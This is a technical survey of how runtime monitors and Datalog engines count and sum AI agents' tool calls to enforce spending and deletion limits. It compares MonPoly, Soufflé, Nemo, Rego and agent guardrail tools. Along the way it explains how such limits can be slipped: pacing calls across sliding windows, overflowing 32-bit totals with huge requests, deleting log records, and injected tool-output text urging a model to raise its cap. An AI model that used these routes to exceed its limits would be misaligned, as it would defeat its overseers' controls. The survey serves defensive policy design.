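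Their own fraud rules use the timestamp as the identifier, which separates withdrawals made on different days. But if the clock counts whole days, as the 31-day interval suggests, three withdrawals of 5,000 on the same day add up to only 5,000.

### Formulas with finite results

A formula containing "not" can have infinitely many results. In $p(x) \land \neg q(x, y)$, once $p$ holds for some $x$, almost every possible $y$ satisfies the second part, so a monitor can't list or sum them all.

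Basin and colleagues therefore allow only formulas built according to a set of syntactic rules. Event atoms are safe because the log contains finitely many events at each time point. A negated formula may appear only next to a positive one that supplies values for its variables. A comparison may filter existing results, but it may introduce a new variable only if the known values leave finitely many possibilities for it. For example, `z = x + y` may introduce z when x and y are known, but `x < y` may not introduce y when only x is known, because infinitely many numbers are larger than x. Any formula that follows these rules may go inside an aggregate.

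The rules depend only on a formula and its direct parts, so the check is simple and the monitor can evaluate an accepted formula from the inside out without rewriting it. But they exclude some formulas with finite results. Both sample limits satisfy the rules because each only filters a computed number.

### Six fraud rules and 2,000 days of withdrawals

Basin and colleagues built the aggregates into MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL, and tested it on six rules for bank withdrawals. The artificial logs covered 400 to 2,000 days and had 500 users, or 100 for the last rule, who each made five withdrawals a day on average. The longest logs with 500 users thus had about 5 million withdrawals.

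The baselines were PostgreSQL, an ordinary database, and STREAM, a system for queries over live data. All three ran on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. The times in seconds for the 2,000-day logs were:

| Rule | STREAM | MonPoly | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user withdraws at most $10,000 in 31 days | 14 | 48 | 1,650 |
| The same, but only while the user's limit is switched on | 28 | 50 | over 3,600 |
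| The same, with a limit that each user sets | failed | 101 | over 3,600 |
| The largest withdrawal in a week is at most twice the 91-day average | failed | 110 | 3,458 |
| Users make at most 150 withdrawals on average in 31 days | 19 | 48 | 1,650 |
| A user has at most 5 peaks in 31 days | 59 | 395 | 2,099 |

A peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the user's average over the last 31 days, so the last rule nests one aggregate in another.

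MonPoly's running time grew in proportion to the length of the log. For the first rule, it rose from 9 seconds for a 400-day log to 48 seconds for a 2,000-day log, while PostgreSQL's rose from 76 seconds to 1,650. MonPoly used less than 50 MB of memory for every rule, regardless of the log's length.

STREAM was faster on most of the rules it could run, but its only construct for time is a sliding window, so for the rule with a switch, the researchers had to compare how many times each user had turned the limit on and off. MFOTL can express this condition directly as "the user hasn't switched the limit off since switching it on". The same "since" operator finds the most recent limit a user set. An agent policy could use it when a person raises a budget halfway through a run.

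PostgreSQL is a weak baseline because it treats time as ordinary data and has to search the whole log. The researchers also wrote the queries for both competitors themselves. All the times are for processing a finished log, so they don't measure how long one agent call would wait for its verdict. Still, 5 million withdrawals in 48 seconds is about 100,000 a second, far faster than a looping agent makes calls.

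### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

A program that needs only a rate limit can work without a temporal logic. There are three common designs for a limit of N calls per period W.

A *fixed window* divides time into periods of length W and starts a new count in each. The program stores only the current period and its count. The flaw is that a burst of calls can be split across two periods. With a limit of five calls a minute, an agent can make five calls in the last second of one minute and five more in the first second of the next, so ten calls go through in two seconds while each count stays within the limit.

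A *sliding window* covers the period W up to the current moment, as in the 5-minute formulas. To limit calls to N per window, the program can store the times of the last N admitted calls and allow a new one only if the oldest of them has left the window. A spending limit takes more memory because the program has to store the time and amount of every payment in the window, and a total of 2,500 may consist of many small payments.

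A *token bucket* holds up to $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each call takes one token, and the program refuses a call if there isn't a whole token left. It stores the number of tokens and the time of the last update. If $\Delta$ is the time since then, the new level is

$$\min(b,\ \text{tokens} + r\Delta).$$

A full bucket of 5 tokens that gains 5 a minute allows five calls at once and then another every 12 seconds, so ten calls can pass in the first minute. Over any period $W$, a bucket with capacity $b$ and refill rate $r$ allows at most $b + rW$ calls. To guarantee no more than 5 calls in any minute, an author could choose a capacity of 2 and a gain of 3 a minute, but then at most two calls could pass at once.

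All three designs admit every call in the sample run under the 5-minute limits. This holds if the fixed windows start at minutes 0 and 5, and if the buckets start full, have capacities of 3 deletions and 2,500, and refill completely in 5 minutes.

### Keeping a sliding total up to date

Basin and colleagues describe a stored total for each group, which the monitor raises when data enter the window and lowers when data leave it. This avoids adding up the whole window at every call, which would be slow. In the sample run, the 5-minute spending total is 1,000 after c1 and 2,000 after c3. At minute 6, c1 is too old, so the monitor subtracts 1,000. At minute 7 it adds 1,000 for c6, which brings the total back to 2,000.

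If the log has no call identifiers, the same fact can enter the window twice, so the monitor tracks how many copies are in the window and subtracts the amount only when the last copy expires.

This works for counts, sums and averages because subtraction undoes addition, but it doesn't work for a minimum or maximum. If the largest payment in the window is 900 and it expires, the monitor can't work out the next largest from that number alone.

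One way to track the maximum payment in a sliding time window is to keep a queue of the payments that could still be the maximum. When a new payment arrives, the program removes every earlier payment that is the same size or smaller, since the new one will expire later. Suppose payments of 900, 400, 600 and 200 arrive at minutes 0, 2, 3 and 4. The program removes the 400 when the 600 arrives, so the queue ends up holding 900, 600 and 200. When the 900 expires, the maximum is the next payment in the queue, 600. Each payment enters and leaves the queue at most once, so the average work per payment stays constant. To track the minimum, the program instead removes every earlier payment that is the same size or larger.

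A total over the whole run never has to drop old events, so a simple program can compute it by keeping one number. But the general method for evaluating ONCE without an interval stores every distinct result so far. If the results include call identifiers, the stored set grows with every call.

### How much a patient agent can do

A whole-run count can only rise, so a limit of N allows N calls however long the run lasts. A windowed count falls again as calls expire. Suppose a sliding window of length W, including both ends, allows N calls, and the run lasts for a time $T > 0$. Then $\lceil T/W \rceil$ windows, laid end to end, cover the whole run. Each contains at most N calls, so the total is at most

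$$N\lceil T/W \rceil.$$

An agent can reach this bound by making N calls at once, waiting slightly longer than W, and repeating. The other designs have similar bounds:

| Limit | Most calls in any period W | Most calls in a run of length T |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | $N$ | $N$ |
| Sliding window | $N$ | $N\lceil T/W \rceil$ |
| Fixed window | $2N$ | $N(\lceil T/W \rceil + 1)$ |
| Token bucket with $b = N$, $r = N/W$ | $2N$ | $N + \lfloor NT/W \rfloor$ |

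Under the 5-minute sample limits, an agent could delete 36 files in an hour and 864 in a day. It could spend 30,000 in an hour and 720,000 in a day.

Windowed limits are better than whole-run caps at interrupting a fast loop early. At the pace of Mandiant's accounting agent, a limit of 50 calls a minute would have taken effect after about 12 seconds, and a whole-run cap of 5,000 calls after 20 minutes. But if the window counts only admitted calls, the loop could continue at 50 calls a minute, or 3,000 an hour. A policy for payments or deletions should therefore usually have both limits, and the whole-run cap should depend on how much damage the owner can accept.

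*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) uses four verdicts that describe the difference precisely. A property is *currently satisfied* if it holds now but could still fail later, and *permanently satisfied* if it can't fail later. Violations are current or permanent in the same way. "At most three attempts so far" is currently satisfied up to c5 and permanently violated from c7. Any violation of "at most three attempts in the last 5 minutes" is only current, because the agent can wait until the count falls. With ALWAYS in front, a single breach is permanent. An auditor needs the version with ALWAYS, but a monitor that decides on the next call needs only the condition inside it.

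These verdicts can also reveal a problem before any limit is broken. Suppose an agent may spend at most 2,500 and must pay B 1,000 before it finishes. Once it has paid A 2,000, no continuation can meet both requirements, so the violation is permanent even though the agent is still under its cap.

Such foresight isn't always computable. Felli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give the right verdict for every property that compares numbers at different steps. A running total requires such a comparison, since each total is the previous one plus a new amount. They also show that the problem is solvable if each comparison stays within one step, and for some wider classes of properties. The problem doesn't arise for an ordinary spending cap, which depends only on payments so far.

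### Late and missing events

Windowed counts also depend on when events happened. Suppose c2 happens at minute 2, but its record reaches the monitor at minute 8, just before c7. If the monitor used arrival times, it would count four deletion attempts in the last 5 minutes and report a breach, although only three were made in that time.

When each machine has its own clock, timestamps may disagree, and Sánchez and colleagues note that it may be impossible to tell which of two events came first. Even with accurate timestamps, records can arrive in the wrong order. A monitor could hold the records and sort them, but Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, object that this delays verdicts that the waiting records already justify.

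The monitor uses the truth values true, false and unknown. At the start, all of time is one unknown interval. A record from time 3 splits it into an unknown interval before 3, a known point at 3 and an unknown interval after it. The monitor removes an interval between two records once it can establish that nothing happened there, for example because the records have consecutive sequence numbers. Filling in an unknown interval can change a verdict from unknown to true or false, but it never changes a verdict that is already true or false.

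One of their example rules forbids a customer from making any transaction in the three days after a transaction of more than $2,000. If the monitor has records of a $2,500 transaction on day 1 and another on day 3, it can report a violation even if the records from day 2 are missing. To conclude that a customer obeyed the rule, it needs evidence that no transaction took place during any gap in the records for those three days.

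This logic has no counts or sums, but the same reasoning applies to the sample run. If the record of c4 is late, the monitor has received three deletion attempts by the time of c7, with a gap at minute 4. It cannot determine whether there were more than three attempts until the record of c4 arrives. A policy that refuses only proven breaches would allow c7.

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017), an earlier version of the work, describes a prototype that processed hundreds of out-of-order events a second. The 2019 version handled hundreds to thousands, depending on the specification. Either would be fast enough to monitor a typical agent.

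Deliberate gaps are a harder problem, since an attacker who can delete log entries can lower a count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection, reports that nobody has evaluated existing methods for handling incomplete traces on manipulated audit data. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of verified guardrails for agents, blocks an action if data that a rule needs are missing or malformed, because the rule's evaluation then fails. This protects against visibly damaged records, but the deletion of a whole record can't be detected unless the log has sequence numbers or a similar safeguard.

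### From reports to refusals

MonPoly reports violations, and a separate program has to act on them. *Maris* (2025), which enforces privacy policies on groups of agents, runs MonPoly on their actions. Empty output means the action satisfies the policies, and any other output triggers a response the policy author configured. *Maris* lists ONCE with a time interval among its operators, but no count or sum.

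In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), Hublet, Lima and colleagues present EnfGuard, an enforcer for MFOTL with aggregates. They describe it as the first proactive enforcer to support aggregates. A proactive enforcer can issue a command at any time, while a reactive one can respond only when the system acts. A reactive enforcer is enough for an upper limit on calls, because only a new call can raise the count. A rule such as "refund any overpayment within ten minutes" needs a proactive one, since the deadline can pass while the agent does nothing.

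Errors in the monitor are another risk, especially with many windows and nested aggregates. In *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues (2020) proved an executable monitor correct for a related language with aggregates and regular expressions. Such a proof ensures that the monitor follows the formula, but whoever wrote the formula may still have chosen the wrong window or left out the call identifier.

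Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for simple rules. In tests of the newer monitor *Reelay* (2026), first-order rules took about 1 to 15 microseconds per event without time limits and about 5 microseconds with them. The tested rules contain no aggregates, so a sum over a large window could take longer.

MFOTL avoids the disputes about recursive counts because a formula can't refer to itself. An aggregate always applies to a smaller formula inside it, which gives the same order of evaluation as stratification. But without self-reference, formulas can't in general follow chains of arbitrary length, as the `under` relation between an agent and all its sub-agents requires. The survey *SoK* calls it an open question whether monitoring a bounded past is enough for realistic attacks, or whether monitors need recursive rules and can run them with acceptable overhead.

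To check a shared budget over any hour, an author can move the recursion out of the formula. When `reader` makes payment c6, the logger can write one record for each agent responsible for it: `reader`, `searcher`, `buyer` and `main`. The formula then groups the payments by responsible agent and sums each group over the last hour. The logger needs the agents' family tree at the time of the payment, and a Datalog program can supply it.

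## Aggregates in Soufflé and other Datalog engines (2016 to 2026)

FORGE evaluates its policies with Soufflé, an open-source Datalog engine that dates from 2016. *Modern Datalog Engines* (Ketsman and Koutris, 2022) describes Soufflé as a system for analysing computer programs that compiles rules to fast parallel C++ code. It supports recursion, counts and sums, so one program can find all the agents under `main` and add up their payments. But it rejects some natural ways to write a limit, and other engines can compute a different total from the same log.

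### Both sample limits in one program

This program contains the sample run as facts and applies both whole-run limits:

```
.decl payment(c:number, t:number, r:symbol, x:number)
.decl deletion(c:number, t:number, f:symbol)
payment(1, 0, "A", 1000).
deletion(2, 2, "f1").
payment(3, 3, "B", 1000).
deletion(4, 4, "f2").
deletion(5, 6, "f2").
payment(6, 7, "A", 1000).
deletion(7, 8, "f3").
```

.decl attempts(c:number, n:number)
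attempts(c, n) :- deletion(c, _, _),
    n = count : { deletion(d, _, _), d <= c }.

.decl spent(c:number, s:number)
spent(c, s) :- payment(c, _, _, _),
    s = sum x : { payment(d, _, _, x), d <= c }.

.decl Deny(c:number)
Deny(c) :- attempts(c, n), n > 3.
Deny(c) :- spent(c, s), s > 2500.
.output Deny
```

Each `.decl` line declares a relation and the types of its columns, which Soufflé uses to check the rules before it runs them. A `number` is a whole number and a `symbol` is a piece of text. The columns of `payment` are the call, the minute, the recipient and the amount. An underscore stands for any value. The program derives:

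| Call | `attempts` | `spent` | `Deny` |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | | 1,000 | |
| c2 | 1 | | |
| c3 | | 2,000 | |
| c4 | 2 | | |
| c5 | 3 | | |
| c6 | | 3,000 | yes |
| c7 | 4 | | yes |

The whole-run spending formula in temporal logic was false at both c6 and c7. Here `spent` has rows only for payments, so overspending can't block a call that isn't a payment.

For the 5-minute limits, the aggregates also have to compare times:

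```
attempts(c, n) :- deletion(c, t, _),
    n = count : { deletion(d, u, _), d <= c, u + 5 >= t }.
spent(c, s) :- payment(c, t, _, _),
    s = sum x : { payment(d, u, _, x), d <= c, u + 5 >= t }.
```

The count at c7 is now 3 and the sum at c6 is 2,000, so `Deny` is empty. Writing `u + 5 >= t` is safer than writing `u >= t - 5`. If an author declares the times as `unsigned`, a type without negative numbers, then 2 − 5 wraps round to more than four billion. No call has a time that large, so the count would be 0 and the limit would not apply during the first five minutes.

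The program computes a total for every call in the log. With 15,000 payments, it would sum over about 112 million pairs of calls. A monitor needs only the total for the call it is checking, so it can restrict both rules to that call.

### Variables inside and outside the braces

In the rule for `spent`, the atom `payment(c, _, _, _)` gives `c` a value outside the aggregate. According to Soufflé's manual page *Aggregates*, an aggregate that uses such a variable returns one result for each value of that variable. The program therefore gets a separate running total at c1, c3 and c6. The variable `d` occurs only inside the braces, so it ranges over all the payments up to `c`.

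Reusing a variable name can silently disable a limit. If an author writes `count : { deletion(c, _, _) }` in the first rule, `c` still refers to the current call inside the braces, so the aggregate counts only that call and always returns 1.

Grouping works the same way. A rule for the total paid to each recipient needs an atom outside the aggregate that lists the recipients:

```
paid_to(r, s) :- payment(_, _, r, _), s = sum x : payment(_, _, r, x).
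```

The result is 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. In Nemo, the author doesn't have to list the recipients separately.

The outside atom also determines what happens when a group is empty. Suppose a policy lets an agent delete files while its count is below three:

```
may_delete(p) :- agent(p), 3 > count : { deletion(c, _, _), by(c, p) }.
```

An agent that hasn't deleted anything appears in `agent`, so Soufflé evaluates the count for it. Krötzsch notes that such a count can be 0 in Soufflé but never in Nemo. This rule therefore permits the first deletion without the extra rule for zero that Nemo needs. Mangle, another Datalog language, behaves like Nemo. In the example from its documentation, a project without developers doesn't appear in the table of developer counts.

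A sum over an empty body is also 0 in Soufflé, though the manual page doesn't mention this case, so an author who relies on it should test it. A minimum over an empty body has no result, and the rule that contains it doesn't fire. Suppose a policy allows payments only before the agent first reads a secret:

```
Allow(c) :- payment(c, t, _, _), t < min u : secret_read(_, u).
```

If the agent never reads a secret, there is no minimum, so the rule allows no payments. The policy needs another rule that allows a payment when `secret_read` is empty.

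### Every match counts

A Soufflé relation is a set, but Soufflé's aggregates run over all matches of their body. The sum at c6 includes 1,000 three times because three different calls match. Krötzsch's comparison of engines supports this reading. To count the countries in a table of company emissions, he first copies them into a separate Soufflé relation, because otherwise a country with two companies would count twice. In his slides *Soufflé*, Scholz likewise counts blue cars with `count:{Car(_,"blue")}`, which could never return more than 1 if the engine merged all cars of the same colour.

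So Soufflé counts attempts where an author may have meant files. The aggregate `count : deletion(_, _, f)` is 4 for the sample run, although there are only three files. To count files, the author has to remove the duplicates in a separate relation:

```
touched(f) :- deletion(_, _, f).
files(n) :- n = count : touched(_).
```

Extra conditions in the body can inflate a sum. Suppose an author writes `{ payment(d, _, _, x), result(d, m), d <= c }` to sum only payments that have a result in the log. If the payment tool logged both "pending" and "done" for c1, that payment matches twice. The total at c3 becomes 3,000, and the policy wrongly denies c3. A separate relation of calls and amounts, without the result column, fixes this too.

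Missing identifiers cause the opposite error, because Soufflé then merges c1 and c6 when it loads them. Soufflé's counter, `$`, returns a new number at each use, but it can't recover the lost payment. Scholz uses it to order the members of a set arbitrarily, so the logger still has to supply the true order of the calls.

### Finding the call that broke the limit

An audit report should name the call that took the total over the cap. An author might try this:

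```
crossed(c) :- 2500 < sum x : payment(c, _, _, x).
```

Soufflé rejects the rule with a "witness problem" error because `c` gets its value only inside the aggregate and the head tries to use it outside. The sum of 3,000 comes from three payments together, so there is no single `c` to return. Which of them broke the limit depends on their order, and the running totals already contain that:

```
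crossed(k) :- k = min c : { spent(c, s), s > 2500 }.
```

The result is 6. If the total never exceeds the cap, the minimum has no result and `crossed` stays empty.

Soufflé applies the same restriction to a maximum, where a witness would make more sense. To find the largest payment, a rule has to compute the amount first and then look up the calls that match it:

```
largest(c, m) :- m = max x : payment(_, _, _, x), payment(c, _, _, m).
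```

In the sample run, this returns all three payments because they are equal. An author who wants only one has to specify which one, such as the earliest.

### Aggregates inside aggregates

Soufflé doesn't allow one aggregate inside another. A policy could run into this with a limit on how many recipients may receive more than 1,500 each, since it has to count recipients according to a sum. The solution is to give the inner sum its own relation, and `paid_to` already exists:

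```
heavy(n) :- n = count : { paid_to(_, s), s > 1500 }.
```

Only A received more than 1,500, so `n` is 1. The separate relation also prevents double counting. A received two payments, so a count directly over payments would include it twice. The temporal logic of Basin and colleagues does allow nesting, so translating their rule about withdrawal peaks into Soufflé requires a separate relation for each level.

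### Counts that affect themselves

Scholz gives the restriction on recursion: an aggregate's result may not feed, directly or indirectly, into the relation that it summarises. Krötzsch lists Soufflé, Nemo and the commercial engine RDFox as systems that require stratified aggregates. This rule therefore fails to compile:

```
allowed(c) :- deletion(c, _, _), 3 > count : { allowed(d), d < c }.
```

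It counts only earlier decisions, so it has exactly one answer for any log. But Soufflé checks which relations depend on which, and `allowed` depends on a count of itself. The earlier quota program with step numbers fails too, because it has a negation in the cycle. An author can replace that negation with the opposite comparison. Let `step(k, 1)` mean that call k is a deletion attempt, and let `step(k, 0)` mean that it's something else:

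```
used(0, 0).
used(k+1, n+1) :- used(k, n), step(k+1, 1), n < 3.
used(k+1, n)   :- used(k, n), step(k+1, 1), n >= 3.
used(k+1, n)   :- used(k, n), step(k+1, 0).
refused(k+1)   :- used(k, n), step(k+1, 1), n >= 3.
```

This is ordinary recursion with arithmetic, which Soufflé accepts. In the sample run, the count reaches 3 at c5 and the program refuses c7. A program can enforce a spending quota in the same way by carrying a sum instead of a count.

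The result can differ from that of the first program, whose `Deny` rules also count refused calls. Suppose the agent requests a new payment of 400 after c7. The first program includes the refused payment c6, gets a total of 3,400 and denies the new payment. The quota version gets 2,000 and allows it.

A monitor that handles one call at a time can use a simpler method, in which the surrounding program records each admitted call as a new input fact after the decision. The policy then counts those facts without recursion, because no rule derives them. The total is correct only if the program records every admitted call before it checks the next one.

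The recursive quarantine rule needs a different rewriting because its agents have no natural order of decision. With a threshold of two, a rule can name two different quarantined sources, as in the early Datalog rule for detecting a fourth deletion. For thresholds stored as facts, the program can count along any fixed order of the agents:

```
nth(y, x, 1)    :- fed(x, y), quarantined(x).
nth(y, z, n+1)  :- nth(y, x, n), fed(z, y), quarantined(z),
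                   ord(x) < ord(z).
quarantined(y)  :- nth(y, _, n), threshold(y, k), n >= k.
```

The function `ord` returns the number under which Soufflé stores a piece of text. Each step moves to an agent with a higher number, so the recursion counts no agent twice and terminates. This gives the same counts as `mcount`. For four sources, it derives 10 facts instead of the 64 lists in the definition by Zaniolo and colleagues. When the scanner has flagged `searcher` and `reader` and every threshold is 2, the rules quarantine `buyer` and then `main`.

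### Deleting the smaller totals

The same method becomes expensive for sums. Suppose an agent goes into quarantine once it has received more than 2,500 in total from quarantined agents, and let `transfer(c, q, y, x)` mean that call c moved the amount x from q to y:

```
got(y, c, x)    :- transfer(c, q, y, x), quarantined(q).
got(y, d, s+x)  :- got(y, c, s), transfer(d, q, y, x),
                   quarantined(q), c < d.
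quarantined(y)  :- got(y, _, s), s > 2500.
```

These rules derive a sum for every combination of transfers. Twenty transfers of different amounts can produce more than a million sums, though only the largest matter. Soufflé can discard the others through *subsumption*, in which, as the Soufflé manual explains, the programmer declares a partial order and the engine deletes facts that others dominate. One more rule is enough here:

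```
got(y, c, s1) <= got(y, c, s2) :- s1 < s2.
```

The engine deletes the fact to the left of `<=`. Twenty transfers then leave only twenty sums, one for each transfer that a sum can end with. With three transfers of 1,000, the sums are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, so the recipient goes into quarantine. As with `msum`, the result is a gross total. If the log records a refund as a negative amount, the rules also derive the sums that skip it, so the largest sum leaves out the refund.

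Unlike a recursive aggregate, subsumption only chooses between existing facts. It can keep the larger of 1,000 and 2,000, but it can't add them. Zucker notes that combining values often takes one rule to compute the combination and another to delete the parts, which he expects to be inefficient.

Deleting a fact also doesn't withdraw conclusions the engine has already drawn from it. In the earlier search for cheap transfers, account B had routes costing 6 and 3. Suppose the program keeps only the cheapest route, and a rule in the same recursion marks an account as expensive if its cost is above 5. If the engine finds the route costing 6 first, it marks B as expensive, and the mark remains after the route costing 3 replaces it. Whether B gets the mark can then depend on the order of evaluation. If the rule were in a higher layer, it would use only the final cost of 3 and wouldn't mark B. Ross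 and Sagiv's conditions would exclude the recursive version, because a lower minimum can make "above 5" false.

### Sums too large for the number type

Soufflé stores numbers in 32 bits unless it is built with the 64-bit option, which is off by default. The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647, or $21,474,836.47 if a log records amounts in cents. A larger sum normally wraps around to a negative number, so it passes any check that the total is under a spending cap.

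Overflow can defeat even a $2,500 cap because the agent chooses the amount it requests. After c1 and c3, the total is 200,000 cents. If the agent then requests $21,474,836.47, the sum wraps to −2,147,283,649 cents and `Deny` stays empty.

A separate limit on each payment stops that request but not a persistent loop, because the first program also adds refused payments to the sum. An agent that kept requesting $2,500 would wrap the sum on request 8,590, after about 34 minutes at the pace of the accounting agent in Mandiant's case study. The policy would then allow about $21.5 million in payments before the total exceeded the cap again.

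A 64-bit build makes such a loop impractical, but one enormous request could still wrap the sum. A policy should therefore limit single payments and leave refused calls out of the total. In a quota with a running sum `s`, the condition `x <= 250000 - s` is safer than `s + x <= 250000`, because `s` never exceeds the cap and the subtraction can't overflow. The amount `x` must also be positive.

Soufflé's `float` type doesn't solve the problem at its default size of 32 bits. A 32-bit float can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216, and adding 1 to that number leaves it unchanged. A total in cents could stop growing at $167,772.16 while the agent kept making one-cent payments.

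The Docker recipe on the installation page builds a 64-bit version of Soufflé, while the ordinary build command produces a 32-bit one. The same policy could therefore produce different verdicts on two machines running the same release.

### Other engines

Ketsman and Koutris warn that some engines combine features in ways that make the meaning of a program imprecise. Several of the alternatives to Soufflé aren't pure Datalog engines:

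- FlowLog accepts a dialect compatible with Soufflé, and Differential Datalog updates its results as facts change instead of starting again.
- Ascent embeds Datalog in the programming language Rust, and Flix is a programming language with Datalog built in.
- egglog combines Datalog with reasoning about equal expressions.
- Logica translates rules into SQL.
- Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a general engine for access decisions.

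| Language | Aggregates | Sets or multisets | Aggregate inside its own recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soufflé | count, sum, min, max, mean | sets, but aggregates use every match | no, though subsumption can keep a min or max |
| FlowLog | count, sum, min, max | sets | not mentioned in its overview |
| Differential Datalog | count, sum, min, max, custom functions | sets, or multisets if declared | no |
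| Ascent | count, sum, min, max, mean, custom functions | sets | only through lattices |
| Flix | lattice operations | sets and lattice values | yes, for lattices |
| egglog | merge functions such as min and max | one value per key | yes, through merge functions |
| Nemo | count, sum, min, max | sets | no |
| Logica | count, sum, min, max, lists | multisets unless the rule has `distinct` | yes, by default for a fixed number of rounds |
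| Rego | count, sum, product, min, max | arrays or sets | no recursion at all |

None of these languages has a window operator like the interval on ONCE, so a policy for "any 5 minutes" has to compare timestamps, as in the Soufflé program.

Krötzsch finds that very few tools have taken recursive aggregates beyond the prototype stage, and Flix is his main exception. Flix and egglog suit minimum and maximum, which, unlike a sum, don't change when the same value is combined twice. A commenter in the SWI-Prolog forum thread *Using sum in subsumptive tabling* calls a similar use of sums dubious because the total depends on whether the program derives the same answer more than once. If an egglog function merged payments by addition, setting the same payment twice could charge the agent twice.

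### The same log with different verdicts

At c6, the correct total is 3,000 and a policy should deny the payment. Whether it does depends on how the author writes the sum, even if every payment has a call identifier:

| How the policy adds up payments | Total at c6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Soufflé, `sum x : payment(_, _, _, x)` | 3,000 | deny |
| Nemo, `#sum(?x)` | 1,000 | allow |
| Nemo, `#sum(?x, ?c)` | 3,000 | deny |
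| Rego, `sum` over an array of amounts | 3,000 | deny |
| Rego, `sum` over a set of amounts | 1,000 | allow |
| Logica, sum over the payment rows | 3,000 | deny |

Krötzsch reports that the answer-set solver clingo, like Nemo, removes duplicates before it aggregates. In Rego, a reviewer could easily miss the difference between the two versions because only the brackets change. Square brackets collect the amounts in an array, and curly brackets collect them in a set.

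Scallop, a language that combines Datalog with machine learning, makes the identifier part of its aggregate syntax. In an example from its documentation, three people have sales of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,000, and `sum[p](sp: sales(p, sp))` returns 3,200. The `p` in brackets identifies each person, so the sum includes both sales of 1,000.

FlowLog's similarity to Soufflé doesn't establish whether it merges equal values when it sums them. FlowLog's *Language Overview* puts the aggregate in the rule's head, as Nemo does, so the sample program needs rewriting anyway. The overview's example sums a variable that is always 1 over all two-step paths between two points. If FlowLog merged equal values, that sum would always be 1. The example makes more sense if every path counts, but the overview gives no output to confirm it. A rule author can test the rule with two equal payments before relying on it.

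FlowLog also has an extended mode. According to the documentation of its build library, recursion in ordinary rules is an error in this mode, so the two rules for `under` would have to move into an explicit `loop` block before the policy could add up a shared budget.

Counts can diverge in the opposite direction. At c7, Soufflé's `count : deletion(_, _, f)` counts attempts and returns 4, so the call is denied, while Nemo's `#count(?f)` counts distinct files and returns 3, so the call is allowed. The policy's author may have wanted either. The sample run contains both a repeated amount and a repeated file, which makes it a useful test when moving a policy to another engine. The test should also include one very large payment, because the sample run won't reveal an overflow.

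## What agent rule languages can count (2025 to 2026)

Soufflé can compute both sample totals from a log, but many policy tools never pass a log to their rules. Palumbo and colleagues note that access-control systems such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent are mostly used where a decision depends on the requester, their groups and the resource they want to use. In those cases, the program that runs the agent usually has to keep the count.

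### A limit that the application has to enforce

Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, part of the tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, sets a limit of three calls in a policy file:

```
defaults:
  action: allow
  max_tool_calls: 3
```

The toolkit's policy evaluator doesn't enforce this number. The application has to read it, keep its own counter and stop the agent, which the tutorial does in a short Python loop. If a developer loads the same file into an application without such a loop, the other rules still work, but the agent can make any number of calls. A developer can't tell from the file alone whether an application enforces the limit.

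The loop counts calls to all tools together, so it would stop the sample run before c4, after two payments and one deletion. A limit on deletions alone needs a separate counter in the application, and a spending limit needs a running sum. The tutorial also provides a token bucket for per-second limits, but the application has to call it.

Such a counter has a clear meaning because each check depends only on earlier calls. The tutorial's loop increments the counter before the task runs, so failed calls count. The main risk is losing the count. If it exists only in a Python variable, a restart resets it to zero, and two processes that load the same file each allow three calls.

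### Matching repeated calls in a trace

Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* describes a rule language that matches patterns in an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Its `count` quantifier puts the deletion limit into the rule itself:

```
raise "Too many deletions" if:
    count(min=4):
        (call: ToolCall)
        call is tool:delete_file
```

The rule raises an error once four calls match the pattern, which happens at c7. `min` is the first forbidden count, so an author who wrote "at most three" as `min=3` would stop the agent at its third deletion.

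The quantifier counts the different calls that `call` can refer to, so two payments of 1,000 to A should count as two. In the example traces in Invariant Labs' *Loop Detection*, several calls share the same ID. If the rules match these traces, as the page implies, the quantifier must distinguish calls by something other than their IDs, such as their position in the trace.

The same page detects three retries without `count`. Its rule names three calls and joins them with an arrow that means "followed by", so the rule's length sets the limit, as in the early Datalog rule for a fourth deletion. The page describes a retry as a repeated call with no change in its input or output, but the rule compares only the tool's name, so it would also flag status checks on three different servers.

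`count` can also take a maximum. One example matches a call followed by 2 to 10 more calls to the same tool. Invariant Labs says the rule doesn't trigger when there are more than 10 calls, but as written it should still match a run of 20, because the pattern can start at any matching call and the tenth is followed by exactly ten more. A rule meant to limit repeated calls is safer without a maximum, since a longer loop is a worse violation.

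The rule reference does not describe a sum or a time window. An author can still guarantee a spending cap by limiting both the size and the number of payments. Two payments of at most 1,250 each can't exceed 2,500. These limits would stop the sample run at c6, but they would also refuse a third payment of 10.

Progent, another policy system for agents, restricts single calls. According to Tiffany and colleagues, it adapts to earlier steps by giving tool outputs to a language model, which can rewrite the rules. In principle, the model could track a budget this way. After c1 and c3, it would lower the cap on the next payment from 2,500 to 500, and c6 would fail. But the budget would hold only if the model subtracted correctly after every payment and ignored any text in a tool output calling for a higher cap.

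Palumbo and colleagues' comparison of agent policy languages lists AgentSpec as lacking recursive queries. The comparison doesn't cover counting, so it doesn't show whether an AgentSpec rule can limit repeated calls.

### A sum in a FORGE policy

Palumbo and colleagues describe FORGE's language as Datalog with stratified negation and foreign functions (functions written in another programming language that a rule can call). Their description doesn't mention aggregates, but Soufflé supports them, and one policy in the paper's appendix uses a sum.

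The policy governs a coding agent in the editor VS Code. The agent may not push code to a shared repository until a security scanner has passed every edit. To discourage it from piling up edits and scanning only at the end, another rule blocks further edits once more than 1,000 changed lines are waiting for a passing scan. With shorter names and two rules merged, it looks like this:

```
unscanned(e, n) :- edit(e, n), not scanned(e).
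total(t) :- t = sum n : { unscanned(_, n) }.
Deny(a) :- IsEdit(a), total(t), t > 1000.
```

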